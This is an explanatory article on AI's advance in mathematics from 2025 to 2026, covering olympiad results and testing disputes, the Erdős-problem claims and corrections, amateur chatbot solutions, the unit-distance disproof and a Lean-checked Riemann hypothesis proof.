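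The companies answered part of this concern. Brown said OpenAI's model had used no tools and looked up no documents while solving the problems, although the company had trained it on carefully chosen mathematical data. DeepMind disclosed the time limit, the collection of solutions and the hints. Neither company said how much computing power it had used. A limit of 4.5 hours means little without that figure, because a company can run many copies of a model at once.

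The wording of the instructions could also matter. Problem 4 described a sequence in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors (divisors smaller than the number itself) of the one before, and asked which numbers could come first. The number 6 works because its proper divisors, 1, 2 and 3, add up to 6, so the sequence stays at 6. Every possible first number is a multiple of 6. A participant in the coordinator discussion said they would call it cheating if the number 6 appeared anywhere in the prompt for this problem. DeepMind described its hints as general, but readers could not judge that without seeing them.

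Outside researchers soon showed how much the procedure could change a score. Riehl reported that when the testing site MathArena gave the 2025 problems to public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, none produced a completely correct solution. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, then reached gold-medal level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5 by prompting the model to check and correct its own proofs. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training data might have included the solutions, but the other two came out before the contest, so their improvement strongly supports Tao's point.

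The choice of problems also makes the step from silver to gold look bigger than it was. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem that only five students solved. The five problems the 2025 models solved were all much easier than that one, and the sixth was much harder, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*. The 2025 contest therefore didn't test whether the new models could match AlphaProof on a problem of similar difficulty. Their clearest advances were in speed and in working without a translation, neither of which counts towards the score.

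### Perfect scores in 2026

At the July 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, seven of the 666 students got full marks. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their AI models also got full marks, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. New Scientist seems not to have covered these scores.

The conditions were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and then had a set time to submit their answers. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human help and that it had sent its answers to the IMO for grading. These rules address some of the previous year's complaints, though the report includes no figures for computing power and no explanation of how anyone enforced the ban.

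Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, said he had tried the same questions on four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42. His test is weaker evidence because it was informal and the report doesn't say who marked the answers. But if he is right, the olympiad has become too easy to show which leading model is best at mathematics.

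## July 2025 to 2026: from contest questions to open research problems

In June 2025, a month before the gold-medal announcements, about 100 mathematicians met at the University of Cambridge to discuss how AI could help them write and check proofs in Lean. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the organisers, told New Scientist that the sudden interest was "a little bit overwhelming". He said formalisation used to be "kind of a fringe, niche thing" and that he now found himself popular.

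Thomas Hubert of DeepMind showed how AlphaProof had proved part of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. The start-up Morph Labs presented Trinity, which had translated an entire written proof into Lean. The proof concerned the abc conjecture, a question about the prime factors of three whole numbers where a + b = c. Kevin Buzzard considered this the first demonstration of its kind. Rodrigo Ochigame was less impressed because Morph Labs had posted only one, possibly cherry-picked, output and hadn't said whether it had tried Trinity on other theorems.

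The Cambridge story was about checking and translating mathematics, because people had already proved the theorems in both demonstrations. By the autumn, OpenAI was talking about unsolved problems.

### Ten problems that were not open

Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős problems in early 2023, at first for his own use. By August 2025 his website listed nearly 1,000, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. When Bloom marks a problem "open", he means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it.

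In October 2025, OpenAI made a false claim by treating "open" problems as unsolved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the sequence of posts. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, accurately described ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president, then called them "previously unsolved", although the solutions were already in print.

Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then called it "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, as Nusca recounted in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without the exaggeration.

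His explanation of "open" applied again in January 2026, when a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so most of its successes were again literature searches. This time the researchers themselves distinguished new solutions from old ones.

### Amateurs with chatbots

On 16 January 2026, New Scientist reported that amateurs were solving Erdős problems with chatbots. Two of the most active were Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college before finishing. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem sound easier. Price then gave the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until the solution looked workable.

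Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model, working on its own, had solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

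By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto confirmed the logic using Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic. Nobody on the site could find an earlier proof, so the solution counted as new, unlike the one for Problem 333.

New Scientist reported that these were not the most advanced problems, which was a fair description in January. Barreto told the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity that the harder problems, for which Erdős had offered prizes, were far out of reach of current models. Bloom was worried that some people had concluded from the AI solutions that all Erdős problems were trivial, so on 16 April he published a list of ten that mathematicians had studied intensively for decades. An AI system solved one of them the following month.

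The amateurs' work also depended on experts. Price doesn't consider himself able to verify the solutions he gets from chatbots, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can. In May the two co-wrote, with Terence Tao and others, a paper solving the more significant Problem 1196. Many other people don't ask mathematicians to check their solutions. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that he was seeing more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system had written and checked and that no human had read or would read.

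### Litt's bet and the March feature

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician known for pushing back against AI hype, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked on FrontierMath. Besiroglu set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025). Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, AI can produce number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's most prestigious journals. The AI can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper and gets no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge. Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, which is a good bet for Litt only if he is at least 75% sure of winning.

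Less than a year later, Litt wrote that he expected to lose, in a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He had been gradually shortening his forecasts, but now thought he had also misjudged existing models. He doubted that any part of mathematical research was "intrinsically inaccessible" to them. He still thought the best mathematicians were more original, and said it was unclear how well models could find the analogies that human research relies on.

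New Scientist's feature of 10 March 2026, which covered the bet, was headlined "Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history". Wilkins discussed the story on the magazine's podcast that week. In its description of the episode, the magazine called AI an "existential threat" to mathematicians' work and quoted one professor as saying, "We are running out of places to hide."

The headline was stronger than anything in Litt's statement. He expected AI to write first-rate papers within four years, but he did not expect mathematicians to become redundant. In an essay that February, he imagined a library containing every possible proof and wrote that mathematicians would be thrilled and that his own job, trying to understand things, wouldn't change. In New Scientist's Cambridge story, Tim Gowers had more modestly predicted changes as important as those that email and Google had brought.

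Calling something the biggest change in the history of mathematics ranks it above calculus and the computer. In March 2026 that ranking was still a prediction, since the public evidence consisted mainly of contest scores, progress in formalisation and solutions to some minor Erdős problems. That evidence justified a story about rapid change, and the professor's remark shows that some mathematicians were already alarmed.

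### The unit-distance problem

The problem OpenAI's model solved in May is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

Shrinking the grid produces more pairs of points one unit apart. If one unit equals five grid steps, a point has neighbours one unit away along its row and column, and also three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, each point away from the edge has 12 such neighbours, which gives about 6n pairs. If one unit equals √325 steps, each has 24 neighbours, which gives about 12n pairs.

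By choosing lengths that work in more and more directions, Erdős showed in 1946 that a grid can reach

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better. For any fixed δ above zero, however small, n^(1+δ) pairs should be impossible once n is large enough. The best upper limit anyone had proved, from 1984, was roughly n^(4/3), so there was a wide gap in which he could be wrong.

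On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, Gowers, Litt and Will Sawin, explained and simplified the construction in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It works roughly as follows:

1. Treat each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has absolute value 1. After shrinking the grid by a factor of five, (3 + 4i)/5 is such a difference. It equals (2 + i)/(2 − i), and it exists because 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i).
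2. Move to a larger number system in which a single prime, such as 101, splits into many factors. Every extra pair of factors gives more choices, so the supply of differences with absolute value 1 grows exponentially with the size of the system.
3. Make sure that this gain isn't lost. In larger systems the numbers can be spread more thinly, which leaves fewer points to pair up. A theorem from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich supplies an endless sequence of systems in which the thinning stays under control.
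4. The numbers in such a system form a regular pattern in a space of many dimensions. Take a bounded piece of the pattern and project it onto a plane. The chosen differences keep their length of exactly one, so the flat picture contains a great many unit distances.

The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raises it to 0.014. Even with that value, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the 12n from the simple grid only when n has at least 78 digits. The result is about how fast the number of pairs can grow, and it doesn't give better arrangements for any number of dots that someone could draw.

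OpenAI said the model was general-purpose and that it had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems, with no special preparation for this one. Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. In an extract from its reasoning, the model wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" when it considered number systems as a source of counterexamples.

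### What the mathematicians made of it

Sellke and a colleague at OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved. In October, by contrast, OpenAI had announced ten solutions without consulting the person who kept the list.

Bloom was impressed, but a little less so once he learned that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. In the companion paper he explains that people had missed it because few met all four conditions for finding it: spending serious time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persisting in generalising the old grid and knowing the relevant number theory well. He thought the result had taught mathematicians something about how far number theory could be applied in geometry, but that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required powerful new tools.

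Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon "be all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn the next morning that the result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

Gowers then tried to make this intuition more precise by asking how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct a proof. For the unit-distance result, he thought a few fairly general ones would help a lot, starting with "look for a counterexample". He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's famous earlier proof about distances would need many more. He called this wild speculation, and still expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

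He also wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the Annals "without any hesitation". Litt's bet uses the Annals as its standard of quality but also limits the cost, and outsiders don't know how much this proof cost to find.

Within days, mathematicians used related ideas on another problem, Erdős's sum-product conjecture. It says that if you form all the sums of two numbers from a set, and all the products, at least one of the two collections is always nearly as large as possible. The numbers from 1 to 100, for example, have few different sums but many different products, while 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have many different sums but few different products. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues, gives sets for which neither collection is that large. The conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

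Bloom told Wilkins that this had surprised him because he had already thought about the problem a good deal. "Once you know that something might be possible," he said, "you're willing to try a bit harder." Smithsonian magazine later quoted these remarks. Wilkins's interview gave an example of an AI result changing what a mathematician thought was worth attempting, after which people did the next piece of work. The argument over whether AI would replace mathematicians tended to leave out this kind of effect.

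### From June to November 2026

AI did less well on the next test, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians that gives models research-level problems they have not seen before. Castelvecchi reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that the best model in the second round scored 6 out of 10, below the level of top mathematicians. In March, New Scientist had written in a podcast description that AI was "starting to solve mathematical theorems better than humans". In June that was true of particular problems but not of mathematics in general.

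On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three Erdős problems. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, wrote that the release had deeply shaken mathematicians, but that anyone following AI closely had known it was coming.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is a small share, but nobody could have read all the others in a day. The Xena Project, a blog about Lean, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. The rest need human readers, so Bloom's complaint about papers that nobody reads now applied to a leading laboratory's work as well as to amateurs'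 work.

The release at least gave some idea of the failure rate, which Ochigame had found missing from the Trinity demonstration in 2025. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The model therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis says that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is ½. Alpöge published the Lean code the same day, as Pagel notes. The code has since passed independent checks.

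This result removed the reassurance that Gowers had briefly found in May, because it is a proof and not a counterexample. It had taken six months, about as soon as he had feared. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do alone, because Alpöge, a professional mathematician, worked with the model. The Irish Times' *The end of maths as we know it?* (2026), by contrast, described technology companies boasting of a future with "zero human involvement".

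Bloom asked whether an AI proof teaches people anything, and that has become harder to answer as the proofs have grown. A month before Alpöge's announcement, specialists were able to work through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about the same function. One of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine. Nobody can work through the 17 million lines of Lean in the Riemann hypothesis proof in the same way.

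By then the March headline looked much less like an exaggeration. Ben Green of the University of Oxford, who helped to convene a meeting at the Royal Society on how mathematicians should respond, opened it by saying that there was "the potential for a golden age of mathematics", but that much of what mathematicians value was under threat. More than 750 people watched online, according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*
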